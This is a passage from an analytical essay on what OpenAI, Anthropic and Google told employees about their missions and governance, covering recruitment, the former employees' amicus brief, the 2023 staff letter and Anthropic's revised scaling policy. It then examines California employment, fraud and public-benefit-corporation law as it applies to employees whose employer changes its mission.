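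Employees were not parties either, and their position is more mixed. Those with equity gained from the end of the profit cap, since their shares can now rise without limit. Those who joined because the mission came first keep a version of that promise on safety, where they would probably care about it most. But California's terms give employees no right to take a concern to the safety committee and no protection if they do. The memorandum gives them almost no role beyond requiring the PBC to lend them to the Foundation when the Foundation reasonably needs them.

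## What employees were promised and what they gave up

Employees had no part in the October 2025 settlement, although some had arguably given OpenAI more than most of its donors had. Their contribution was forgone salary and years of work, so they have no receipt showing the amount or the terms.

An employee relied on a mission only if they acted on it and are worse off now that it has changed. Plenty of evidence shows what leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told their staff. Much less is public about who would have worked elsewhere if they hadn't been told this, or what employees gave up by joining.

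### Promises about a cause

Organizational psychologists use the term psychological contract for what an employee believes the employer has promised, whether or not it is legally binding. A new hire may take a manager's hint about promotion as a promise that hard work will earn one. If someone else gets the promotion, the employee has no case in court but may still feel cheated and work less hard or leave.

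Earlier research on psychological contracts mostly dealt with pay, job security, loyalty and personal support. *Violations of Principle* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2003) added promises about a cause, which it called ideological. The employer credibly commits to a principle, and the employee works partly for the sake of it. A nurse might accept low pay from a hospital because it treats people without insurance.

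Suppose the hospital stops treating those patients and gives the nurse a raise. The raise does not make up for breaking the promise she cared about most, because that promise was about what happens to other people. Similarly, an employee of an AI company could become rich from a change of mission and still have a sincere complaint about it.

A psychological contract exists in the employee's mind, so it can include promises that nobody made. An employee's belief in a promise creates a moral obligation only if the employer caused that belief, or at least knew about it and benefited from leaving it uncorrected.

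### Donated labor

Donated labor is work that someone does for less than another employer would pay, because they support the cause. Suppose a nonprofit AI lab offers a researcher $300,000 a year and a competitor offers $500,000. If she chooses the lab for its mission, she gives up $800,000 in pay over four years. The lab's finances would have been the same if it had paid her $500,000 and she had donated $200,000 back each year. The tax treatment is similar too, since a donor can deduct a gift and an employee pays no tax on salary she never receives.

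The pay gap can overstate what she gave up for the mission, because she may also have liked the lab's research or her colleagues. If she would have taken $420,000 from an ordinary company with equally appealing work and colleagues, the mission accounts for only $120,000 of the gap each year, or $480,000 in all.

Equity makes the calculation harder. Suppose the lab also gave her shares that looked nearly worthless when she joined but are worth $8 million after it drops its limit on investors' profits. She has gained ten times what she gave up, so she can hardly ask for back pay. But she accepted the lower salary to support the lab's original mission, and she might never have agreed to sell that mission for $8 million. Some of the shares' value may even come from dropping the profit limit that attracted her to the lab.

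Her complaint is stronger if she objected when it could still have made a difference than if she supported the change or kept quiet to protect her shares. A colleague who left before receiving any shares has lost the $800,000 with nothing to offset the loss.

### Experiments on mission and pay

Several experiments support the idea that people will accept lower pay to work for a cause. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told a randomly chosen group about the employer's social responsibility. That group asked for less money than the others for the same work.

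In *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity*, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2015) paid people to do an online task and, for some of them, also donated to a charity the worker had chosen. Productivity rose by 13%, whether the donation was a fixed sum or grew with output. The least productive workers improved by 30%, while the most productive did not respond. When participants could choose their own mix of rewards, half gave up some of their pay to increase the donation.

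People also care about why an employer supports a cause. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2021), a study with an Italian firm, found that donations could backfire when the firm used them to get more work out of people. Cash bonuses used for the same purpose raised effort. Workers apparently took a calculated donation as a sign of what kind of employer they had.

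These effects apply to AI companies in the same direction, but not at the same size. The experiments involved small tasks for small sums, while an AI researcher may be deciding about years of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars. The charity was also separate from the job, whereas AI researchers' own work is supposed to serve the mission. Most importantly, the experiments measured how people responded when a cause was added, not how they responded when it was removed after they had accepted lower pay for it, as happens when a mission changes.

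### What OpenAI's first recruits gave up

OpenAI's founders expected the mission to make up for lower pay. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a draft opening for the launch announcement that Musk sent Altman three days before the launch in December 2015. Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". His draft said that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" but that the founders believed "the goal and the structure are right". Altman kept both remarks in his own version.

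The published announcement left out the warning about pay, but the draft is still good evidence that the founders expected researchers to accept less money in return for a goal and a structure. Of these terms, OpenAI later changed the structure most.

In February 2016, Greg Brockman asked Musk for advice on pay and listed what several people were earning or could earn elsewhere.

| Recruit | Elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms |
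|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (verbal offer from Facebook) | $275,000 plus stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (current pay at Facebook) | $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (current pay at Google) | $275,000 plus stock |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (offer from DeepMind) | $275,000 plus stock |

The stock was in Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman ran at the time. It was worth about $260,000 at the rate Brockman used to convert bonuses into stock. Even if OpenAI had granted that much every year, Zaremba would have given up roughly $700,000 a year and Goodfellow more than $200,000. Schulman gave up nothing compared with the offer listed for him. The size of the sacrifice therefore depended on the person, and anyone who claims to have made one needs to show what the alternative was.

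Tulloch was worried about the pay cut. Brockman wondered whether to hold firm and hire him only if he was "excited enough to take that kind of paycut". Musk answered, "Let's go higher." OpenAI's leaders were glad when people accepted less pay, but they did not insist on it when they thought they might lose someone. They had never planned to rely on sacrifice alone. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman wanted the staff to get "startup-like compensation if it works".

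Just before OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000. In return, Brockman wrote, it asked each of them for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers" and to rely on OpenAI to take care of them. The promise had no legal force, but an employer that asks staff to turn down other offers on trust takes on some moral responsibility for what they lose by doing so.

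### Openness as a recruiting tool

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about how open OpenAI should be. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it came closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

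When OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's first lawsuit, it quoted this email to show that he had never expected it to open-source AGI. The quotation in the post's main text stopped just before the words about recruitment. But OpenAI published copies of the emails with the post, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted the sentence in full.

Sutskever's email shows that OpenAI's leaders knew openness attracted researchers and already expected to reduce it. A researcher who joined that month because OpenAI shared its work would have wanted to know that. In OpenAI's defense, Brockman did not plan to keep the expected change secret. In March 2016 he drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, for instance if a technology was dangerous. By 2018 any applicant could read in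 the Charter that OpenAI expected to publish less. The complaint about openness is therefore fairly strong for the earliest recruits and weak for anyone who joined after the Charter.

In September 2017, after talks about a for-profit company had broken down, Shivon Zilis emailed Musk that almost everyone at OpenAI had heard that the for-profit structure was not happening. Four months later, Brockman emailed Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and his first suggestion for keeping it was "Try our best to remain a non-profit". He also wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. In March 2019, OpenAI created its capped-profit arm.

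None of this was a promise to remain a nonprofit forever. "Try our best" leaves room for failure, and the news in 2017 was about a decision just made. But when people turned down other jobs in 2018, OpenAI's leaders were deliberately using its nonprofit status to compete for staff.

OpenAI's leaders sometimes consulted the staff. In January 2018 they were considering raising money by selling digital tokens, known as an initial coin offering. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns and that he would ask the whole team for its views, because it was "really important we get buy-in". OpenAI dropped the idea soon afterwards, though Musk had also refused to support it.

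### The brief of twelve former employees

On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to let them file an amicus brief in Musk's case, a filing in which non-parties offer the court information or arguments. They objected to OpenAI's December 2024 plan. The twelve, represented by Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, mostly on AI safety or policy.

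The brief gives the most detailed account of what OpenAI told its staff about its structure. According to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), the twelve former employees recalled executives repeatedly stressing the importance of nonprofit oversight to the mission. All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* quotes passages on recruitment, according to which OpenAI commonly told candidates that its governance set it apart from competitors such as Google and Anthropic. It used the same argument to keep employees who were considering leaving, including some of the twelve. At a staff meeting in late 2020, Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "paramount".

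Some recruits relied on these statements when deciding where to work. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that, according to the brief, they turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical. The article gives no names or salaries. The twelve also argued that without nonprofit control, the Charter's promise to stop competing would no longer be credible, because shareholders would want OpenAI to race. Lessig wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*.

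One of the twelve, Todor Markov, made a harsher accusation in a separate declaration. He had come to see the Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) explains why. OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticize it, and Markov believed that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about these agreements. He concluded that Altman was probably also insincere about the Charter.

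Markov was speaking against his financial interest, since much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and a win for Musk could have cut its value. But he also worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His inference that the mission was a smoke screen is weaker than his evidence about the agreements. A leader who misleads staff about exit paperwork deserves less trust in general, but may still have meant what he said about the mission. The emails from 2015 to 2018 suggest that the founders believed in the mission and also found it useful for hiring.

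OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", used the public benefit corporation structure. OpenAI did not address what it had told recruits, but it is fair to ask how much nonprofit control matters to people who have since joined a company without it. They could answer that Anthropic never offered them nonprofit control, so it has not taken any away. Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI who also moved to Anthropic, put the complaint this way: "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI."

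Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief. In a footnote to her ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss some of Musk's claims, she wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide. A motion to dismiss asks whether a complaint would succeed in law if its facts were true, so further evidence is irrelevant. A commenter on *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* explained that the former employees could have given their evidence in other ways, such as by testifying for one of the parties, and the other side's lawyers could then have questioned them.

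The refusal is not evidence against the brief, but it means that nobody tested its claims. The twelve people who chose to sign also cannot speak for a staff that had grown to hundreds by 2023, but each person's reliance is a separate matter. If OpenAI told one researcher that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and she turned down Google because of it, her complaint does not depend on how many colleagues joined for the money.

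The twelve got much of what they had asked for when OpenAI dropped the plan a few weeks later and the nonprofit kept formal control. Former employees who joined because of that control can now complain only that it is weaker than they had been told.

### When staff sided against the nonprofit board

The best evidence that OpenAI's employees did not widely rely on nonprofit control comes from November 2023. That month, the nonprofit board fired Altman, using the power that recruiters had presented as OpenAI's advantage. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back.

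In the letter, employees criticized the directors rather than the mission. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and complained that the directors had reportedly said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The board had given the staff almost no explanation. An employee could have believed in nonprofit control and still thought these directors were using it badly.

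Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and those shares would have become nearly worthless if the company collapsed. Some may have signed because everyone around them did. We can't tell from the letter how much each motive mattered, but most of the staff were clearly not willing to defend the board's independence whatever the consequences.

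The signers have a weak claim that OpenAI owed them a strong nonprofit board, since they helped remove one. Their signatures do not bind people who refused to sign or had already left. Similarly, a majority of a charity's donors could not waive the rights of a donor who had restricted a gift.

Many employees have since made a lot of money. In October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The restructuring later that month removed the cap on what the remaining shares could earn. For most people who held equity, these gains must far exceed any salary they gave up. OpenAI can reasonably say it has taken care of them, as Brockman promised in 2015. That claim is weaker for people who left early with little equity, and for those whose complaint was never about money.

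### Career decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic had investors from the beginning and paid well, so its staff did not have to accept a charity's salary. Some may have joined because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic committed to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment from the policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, has given the fullest account of how employees described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes him as saying that employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus when he sailed past the Sirens. Habryka wrote that when he asked employees about an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the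 state of the art, they disputed that the company had ever promised this, but told him that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

A written exchange supports part of his account. In 2023 someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear", and accused the critic of not having read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had only been explaining the text as it stood, not predicting that it would never change. His defense is literally correct, because the policy had always allowed for revision. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do, and most readers would have taken Hubinger's reply as reassurance about that.

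But Habryka was an outsider, and his account covers what employees said, not why they had taken their jobs. A commenter who posts as aysja wrote that the change broke a meaningful promise that many people had relied on when deciding where to work. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of it. He could not recall coming across such a case.

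Karnofsky's challenge is fair, because a claim of reliance needs those details and nobody in the exchange named a person who would have turned Anthropic down without the pledge. But the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that there were none. The people most likely to have joined because of the pledge probably still work at Anthropic and hold its shares, so they have little to gain from saying so publicly.

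The most useful testimony comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy. When the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether the company had used its commitments to recruit people worried about safety, Thomas answered that the RSP "definitely played some role", but he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He also conceded that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which he called poor judgment. As an admission, his account carries more weight than a critic's accusation, although "some role" doesn't indicate how many people the RSP influenced.

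Thomas also said he had been fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause was unlikely, so a candidate who asked him might have got a realistic answer. Staff could see early discussion of a policy like the new one from January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it, which gave existing employees time to object or leave. People who accepted jobs in 2025 relying on the policy that was public at the time had no such warning, unless someone told them during hiring that the company was considering a change. These recruits probably have the strongest complaint of anyone at Anthropic.

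Senior employees are in a different position. Habryka pointed out that those he had spoken to had helped write the RSP and had probably taken part in the decision to change it, so it was hard to say who could have deceived them. In his view they had benefited, because the policy made working at Anthropic socially acceptable to people who feared what AI companies were doing. Many had also become very rich. On this account, the people who relied on the policy were mostly junior staff, and friends and colleagues outside the company who stopped criticizing it.

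Few of these people are likely to have lost money. A safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 instead of a nonprofit is almost certainly richer for it. But suppose she believed that building more powerful models was dangerous and was willing to help only because the company had said it would pause. She has now spent two years on work she would have refused on the current terms. She can resign, but she cannot take back what she has contributed, even if her shares are valuable. Thompson and Bunderson's idea of an ideological promise fits her case better than the idea of donated labor.

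### Google's pledge on weapons

Google is a useful comparison because it never had donors. In 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analyzed drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The signers asked for a policy that Google would never build technology for war. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

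Of all the pledges at the three companies, Google's came closest to a bargain with the staff as a group, because employees had made a demand and Google had met much of it. But Google presented the principles as its own position rather than as an agreement. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas and was willing to adapt its approach over time. Employees who stayed because of the pledge had reason to think Google would take it seriously, but less reason to think it was permanent.

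On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that countries were now competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles still referred to international law and human rights. Their argument that circumstances had changed is a serious one, and some of the employees who had opposed Maven may have come to agree with it. But it does not explain why Google could not have kept a narrower ban on weapons, or why it did not first consult the staff who had won the pledge.

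Some employees criticized the change on Google's internal message boards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were trying to join a union, partly over the removal of the pledge and partly over the company's links to the Israeli military. Both responses were much smaller than the one in 2018, and Google did not restore the pledge. Protest had become riskier, since Google had fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. The muted reaction therefore does not prove that employees had stopped caring about the pledge.

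The strongest evidence that anyone gave something up because of Google's promises concerns DeepMind's founders. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, and that Google then broke its promises about the board. If that is right, Hassabis accepted a lower price in exchange for a safeguard, much as a researcher accepts a lower salary to work on a mission. He was one of the two executives who later defended dropping the weapons pledge.

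*OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in its legal fight with the US government over safeguards on its AI. The Google employees among them publicly defended a competitor's limits on what governments can do with AI, but the filing does not show that any of them had joined or stayed at Google because of Google's own limits.

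## What employment and corporate law gives employees

In California, an employee whose company drops the mission she joined for has a strong legal claim only if the company lied to her when it hired her. If the company meant its promise but later broke it, she will usually lose, because California lets employers end most open-ended policies after reasonable notice. Corporate law gives her little more unless she owns a lot of shares.

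Suppose that in 2021 a researcher in Seattle earns $400,000 a year. An executive at an AI lab in San Francisco tells her that a nonprofit will always control the company. She accepts a salary of $300,000, signs an offer letter stating that either side can end the job at any time, and moves. In 2025 the nonprofit gives up control to investors, but she keeps her job and salary. Her case resembles what OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have done. It is more extreme than what happened at OpenAI, where the nonprofit kept formal control.

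### Implied contract

The researcher's offer letter does not mention nonprofit control, so she would have to show that the executive's assurance became part of her contract. California presumes that a job with no fixed term is "at will", so either side can end it at any time and for any reason. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained how an employee can overcome that presumption. John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than 20 years when it closed his six-person unit and let him go. He argued that his long service, his raises and Bechtel's personnel policies amounted to a promise to dismiss him only for good cause.

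The court agreed that an employer and employee can create a contract term through their conduct, without stating it. Judges consider the employer's policies, the length of service, any assurances of continued employment and the customs of the industry. But the employee must show an actual understanding on specific terms, and a vague mix of these factors "shaken together in a bag" does not prove one. Guz's long service and good reviews were not enough by themselves. Bechtel's written policies may have entitled him to a fair layoff procedure, but they did not stop the company from closing his unit.

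Bechtel had also told its staff in writing that their continued employment was not guaranteed. The California Supreme Court counted this against Guz but did not treat it as decisive, because an employer should not be able to use a disclaimer to escape promises it made elsewhere. Guz also relied on the duty of good faith that is part of every contract under California law. The court held that this duty cannot add terms the parties never agreed to, so the researcher could not win just by showing that the lab treated her unfairly.

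Unlike Guz, the researcher was given a specific, personal assurance. But her case is harder because the assurance was about control of the company rather than her job. California courts have found implied promises about dismissal, demotion, severance pay, pensions and rehiring, all of which concern how an employer treats its employees. The lab would say that the executive was only describing who appointed its board. The researcher could answer that nonprofit control was worth $100,000 a year to her and that the executive knew it.

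Even if a jury agreed that a lab broke a contractual promise to an employee by changing its mission, she would struggle to prove a loss. Contract damages are meant to put her where she would be if the lab had kept its promise, and she would then have the same job at the same salary. A court is also very unlikely to restore a company's old structure for the sake of one employee.

### Ending an open-ended promise

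If nonprofit control did become part of her contract, the lab could probably still end it under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised to retrain managers whose jobs it eliminated and move them to other management positions. It said it would maintain the policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. According to an explanatory text, this phrase was not meant as an "easy out" and referred to "a serious financial situation".

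In January 1990 the chief executive warned managers that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 Pacific Bell announced that it would end the policy on April 1, 1992, to become more flexible and competitive. It offered better pensions to managers who stayed, and severance packages to many who left.

Sixty former managers sued Pacific Bell. Fifty-two lost because they had signed releases. The other eight had an unusually clear case because Pacific Bell chose not to argue that the serious change described in its policy had happened. The federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether the company could end the policy without such a change.

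The court held, by four votes to three, that Pacific Bell could end its policy. An employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives employees reasonable notice, and does not interfere with vested benefits (those already earned, such as a pension). Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years, had given at least five months' notice, and had not interfered with pensions.

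Justice Ming Chin's majority opinion treated the policy as a contract that the employer offers and employees accept by continuing to work. Because the employer alone had set the terms, it could change them without the employees' agreement, and managers accepted the new terms by staying after the notice. The managers objected that a promise one side can cancel is not a promise. Chin answered that the promise had value because Pacific Bell had to honor the policy for as long as it was in force. Most other states that had considered the question also allowed such changes.

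The managers also argued that the words "so long as" fixed how long the policy would last. Chin replied that a condition sets a duration only if it refers to an event people can identify when it happens. In his view, nobody could reasonably measure whether a change had materially affected Pacific Bell's business plan, so the policy was indefinite.

In his dissent, Chief Justice Ronald George pointed out that Pacific Bell itself had called the condition "a specific economic standard" and admitted that it had not been met. He also rejected the majority's view of how contracts change, arguing that an employer that wants to withdraw a promise must get the employee's agreement and offer something of value in return. He reasoned that an employee does not agree to the change by continuing to work, because she would lose the same benefit if she quit. Courts in Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois and Wyoming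 had taken a similar position.

George was also troubled by the timing. Pacific Bell made its promise when other jobs were plentiful, to keep managers from leaving, and withdrew it when jobs were scarce and the managers needed it most. The same can happen with a promise about a mission. OpenAI relied on its nonprofit status to recruit when it could not match its competitors' pay, then set out to end nonprofit control when investors were offering billions.

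George was more persuasive about the condition, since a large company can tell whether its business is in serious trouble. The majority had a stronger case for flexibility, because a company that needed every employee's consent could end up with different rules for different people. George accepted that result, writing that a company could offer new employees different terms and negotiate with those it had already promised something. The Ninth Circuit then applied the majority's answer in the company's favor in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*.

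The word "always" therefore gives the researcher less protection than it seems. It doesn't specify a date or event, so a court would probably treat the promise as indefinite. A promise of nonprofit control "until 2030" would protect the researcher better, because Pacific Bell conceded that an employer cannot unilaterally cancel a policy with a definite duration. OpenAI would probably have met the *Asmus* conditions even if it had carried out its December 2024 plan. The nonprofit had controlled it for nine years, and ten months passed between the announcement and the closing of the revised deal.

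The rule is hardest on people who joined shortly before a change. The court counted the six years from the start of Pacific Bell's policy, not from the day each manager was hired. A researcher who moved to San Francisco for the job a month before the announcement might therefore have no better contract claim than someone who had worked under the old structure for years.

### Promissory estoppel

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises that never became contracts. The researcher would have to show that the lab made a clear promise, that she reasonably and foreseeably relied on it, and that she lost something as a result. Many states refuse to apply the doctrine to someone who leaves a job for an at-will position that never materializes. But in California, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a new employer can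 owe a recruit the income she gave up by leaving her old job, even if that job was also at will. The law firm Hogan Lovells also warns employers that at-will employees can sue over promises made while recruiting them.

The lab made the researcher a clear promise, and she gave up a better-paid job because of it. But the lab kept that promise for the four years in which she earned $400,000 less than she would have in Seattle. In return for the lower pay, she got the job she wanted at a lab under nonprofit control. Her losses since the change are harder to value. She may need to find another employer and move again, and her old position may be gone. A court might compensate her for these losses, but it would have little reason to award her the whole pay gap.

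If the change in mission made an employee's shares more valuable, that gain might cancel out her loss. Promissory estoppel offers little to an employee whose only remaining loss is that she no longer believes in her work.

### Fraud in recruitment

The researcher has a much stronger case if the executive was lying. A company commits promissory fraud when it tries to get someone to act by making a promise it does not intend to keep. The employee must also show that she was justified in relying on the promise and that relying on it harmed her. The claim does not depend on whether the promise was enforceable as a contract, so *Asmus* is no defense. Being free to end a policy later doesn't entitle an employer to lie to recruits about whether it plans to keep it.

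The main precedent is the California Supreme Court's *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996). Andrew Lazar was president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York when Rykoff-Sexton recruited him to Los Angeles. He alleged that Rykoff promised him a secure job and large raises but refused him a written contract, saying "our word is our bond". He also alleged that the company was already planning a merger that would probably eliminate his position. He moved his family to California in 1990 and lost the job two years later.

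The court let the fraud claim go ahead, rejecting Rykoff's argument that employees who lose their jobs should be limited to contract claims, but it did not decide whether Lazar's account was true. Rykoff had no power to make Lazar leave New York, so the alleged lies got it something it could not have got honestly. Lazar could seek compensation for uprooting his family and for the income and security he had given up, as well as punitive damages. In *Helmer v. Bingham Toyota Isuzu*, the California Court of Appeal added that an employee lured out of a secure job by promises the employer knew were false can also recover future lost income.

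To bring such a claim against a company, an employee must say who made the false statement, what authority that person had, and when and to whom they made it. The researcher would need to remember the conversation in some detail. She would also need evidence of what the lab's leaders intended in 2021, because their decision in 2025 to end nonprofit control doesn't show that they were already planning it then.

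At OpenAI, such evidence is easier to find for some dates than for others. Greg Brockman's private notes from November 2017 show that he doubted OpenAI's commitment to the nonprofit. They would help someone who joined that winter after an unqualified assurance that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, but would be much less help to a recruit who joined in 2021, when the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm and no plan to change that structure is publicly known.

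If OpenAI had told a recruit in November 2024 that nonprofit control was permanent, her case would be much closer to Lazar's. By then OpenAI had taken investors' money on terms that pushed it to restructure, and it announced its plan to do so the next month. However, the press had reported those terms, so OpenAI could argue that she was not justified in relying on the assurance. There is no public evidence that OpenAI gave anyone this assurance so late.

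### False statements that make someone move

A separate California statute, Section 970 of the Labor Code, forbids persuading someone to move for work by knowingly making false statements about certain subjects, including the "kind, character, or existence" of the work, how long it will last and what it pays. A violation is a misdemeanor, and the employee can recover double her losses.

Legislators wrote the law to protect migrant workers, but courts apply it to professionals too. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2710. Solicitation of Employee by Misrepresentation* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires the employee to prove that the employer knew its statement was false and meant her to rely on it. She must also prove that she reasonably relied on it, changed her residence for the job and was harmed as a result. A temporary move can qualify, but taking a new job across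 town does not.

An at-will clause blocks only some of these claims. In *White v. Smule, Inc.* (2022), a California Court of Appeal case, Kenneth White moved from Washington State to the Bay Area to join Smule, a maker of music apps. Smule had said it needed him to build and lead a project management team, and had described the job as a long-term opportunity. It eliminated his position five months later, within two weeks of receiving his plan for improving its operations.

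White had signed an at-will agreement, so the court held that he could not reasonably have relied on assurances of long-term employment. But he could still reasonably have believed what Smule had told him about the job itself. A jury could infer that Smule had never wanted a team leader and had hired him only for his advice. The California Court of Appeal therefore sent the case back, citing an earlier decision that hiring people at will does not give a company "carte blanche to lie" to them.

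The researcher moved, so she meets a requirement that many other employees fail. If the lab lied and she lost $400,000, she could recover $800,000. The bigger problem is that the statute's list of subjects does not include who controls the employer. She would have to argue that research for a company under nonprofit control is a different kind of work from research for investors, which is a weak argument if her daily tasks were the same. She would have a better claim if the executive had promised that she would lead a safety team that the lab never intended to create.

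### Why employees can't enforce a public benefit

When an AI company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors must balance the interests of employees, among others, against profit. But under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company. Being an employee therefore doesn't give someone the right to sue the directors for failing to weigh employees' interests.

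To sue, a shareholder or group of shareholders must own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025, 2% was worth $10 billion. At a listed company of the same size, a few long-serving employees could meet the $2 million threshold together. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could therefore make it practical for its staff to sue, which few of them could do while the company was private.

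Those employees would still struggle to win. Under the Delaware Code, directors meet their duty to balance these interests if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must also generally have owned stock when the disputed decision was made, which would exclude an employee who received her first shares afterward.

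Shareholders are also entitled to a report, at least every two years, on how the company has promoted its public benefit. The directors set the objectives and choose the standards for measuring success. The company must publish the report only if its certificate or bylaws require it, so an employee without shares might have no right to see it.

Shareholders also vote on changes to the purpose itself. Only the directors can propose such an amendment, according to the teaching site Open Casebook. Under the Delaware Code, the amendment then needs a majority of all outstanding stock entitled to vote, not just of the votes cast. If there are 100 million shares and holders of 70 million vote, an amendment with 45 million votes in favor fails.

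Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) or to stop being one. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) reported that Delaware had reduced this to a majority, which made it easier both to adopt a public benefit and to abandon one. A company can add its own safeguards. For example, OpenAI's PBC needs its nonprofit's written approval to change the mission. Employees who own shares can vote them, but other employees have no vote.

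### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who objects to a change of mission has few legal claims, so she mostly has to rely on her freedom to resign and explain why. For years, doing both at OpenAI could cost an employee all her vested equity, which was often worth far more than her salary. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose the equity.

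Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement when he left that spring. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Most people would find it hard to refuse, so silence from former employees was not good evidence that they were satisfied with OpenAI.

Altman responded publicly within a day or so, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Altman may not have noticed the clause in a long document, but he was still responsible for what he signed. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not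 to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

OpenAI backed down, so no court ruled on whether the agreements were valid. An employee could have argued that OpenAI was offering her nothing new, since she had already earned the shares. Even the majority in *Asmus* protected vested benefits when an employer changed its policies. OpenAI could have replied that its equity documents had always allowed it to cancel the shares, so they had never been fully hers.

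In April 2025, during the dispute over OpenAI's mission, twelve former employees told a federal court that OpenAI had used its control by a nonprofit to recruit them. Before the withdrawal, any of them who had signed the old terms could have put their shares at risk by saying so.

### Protection for reporting safety concerns

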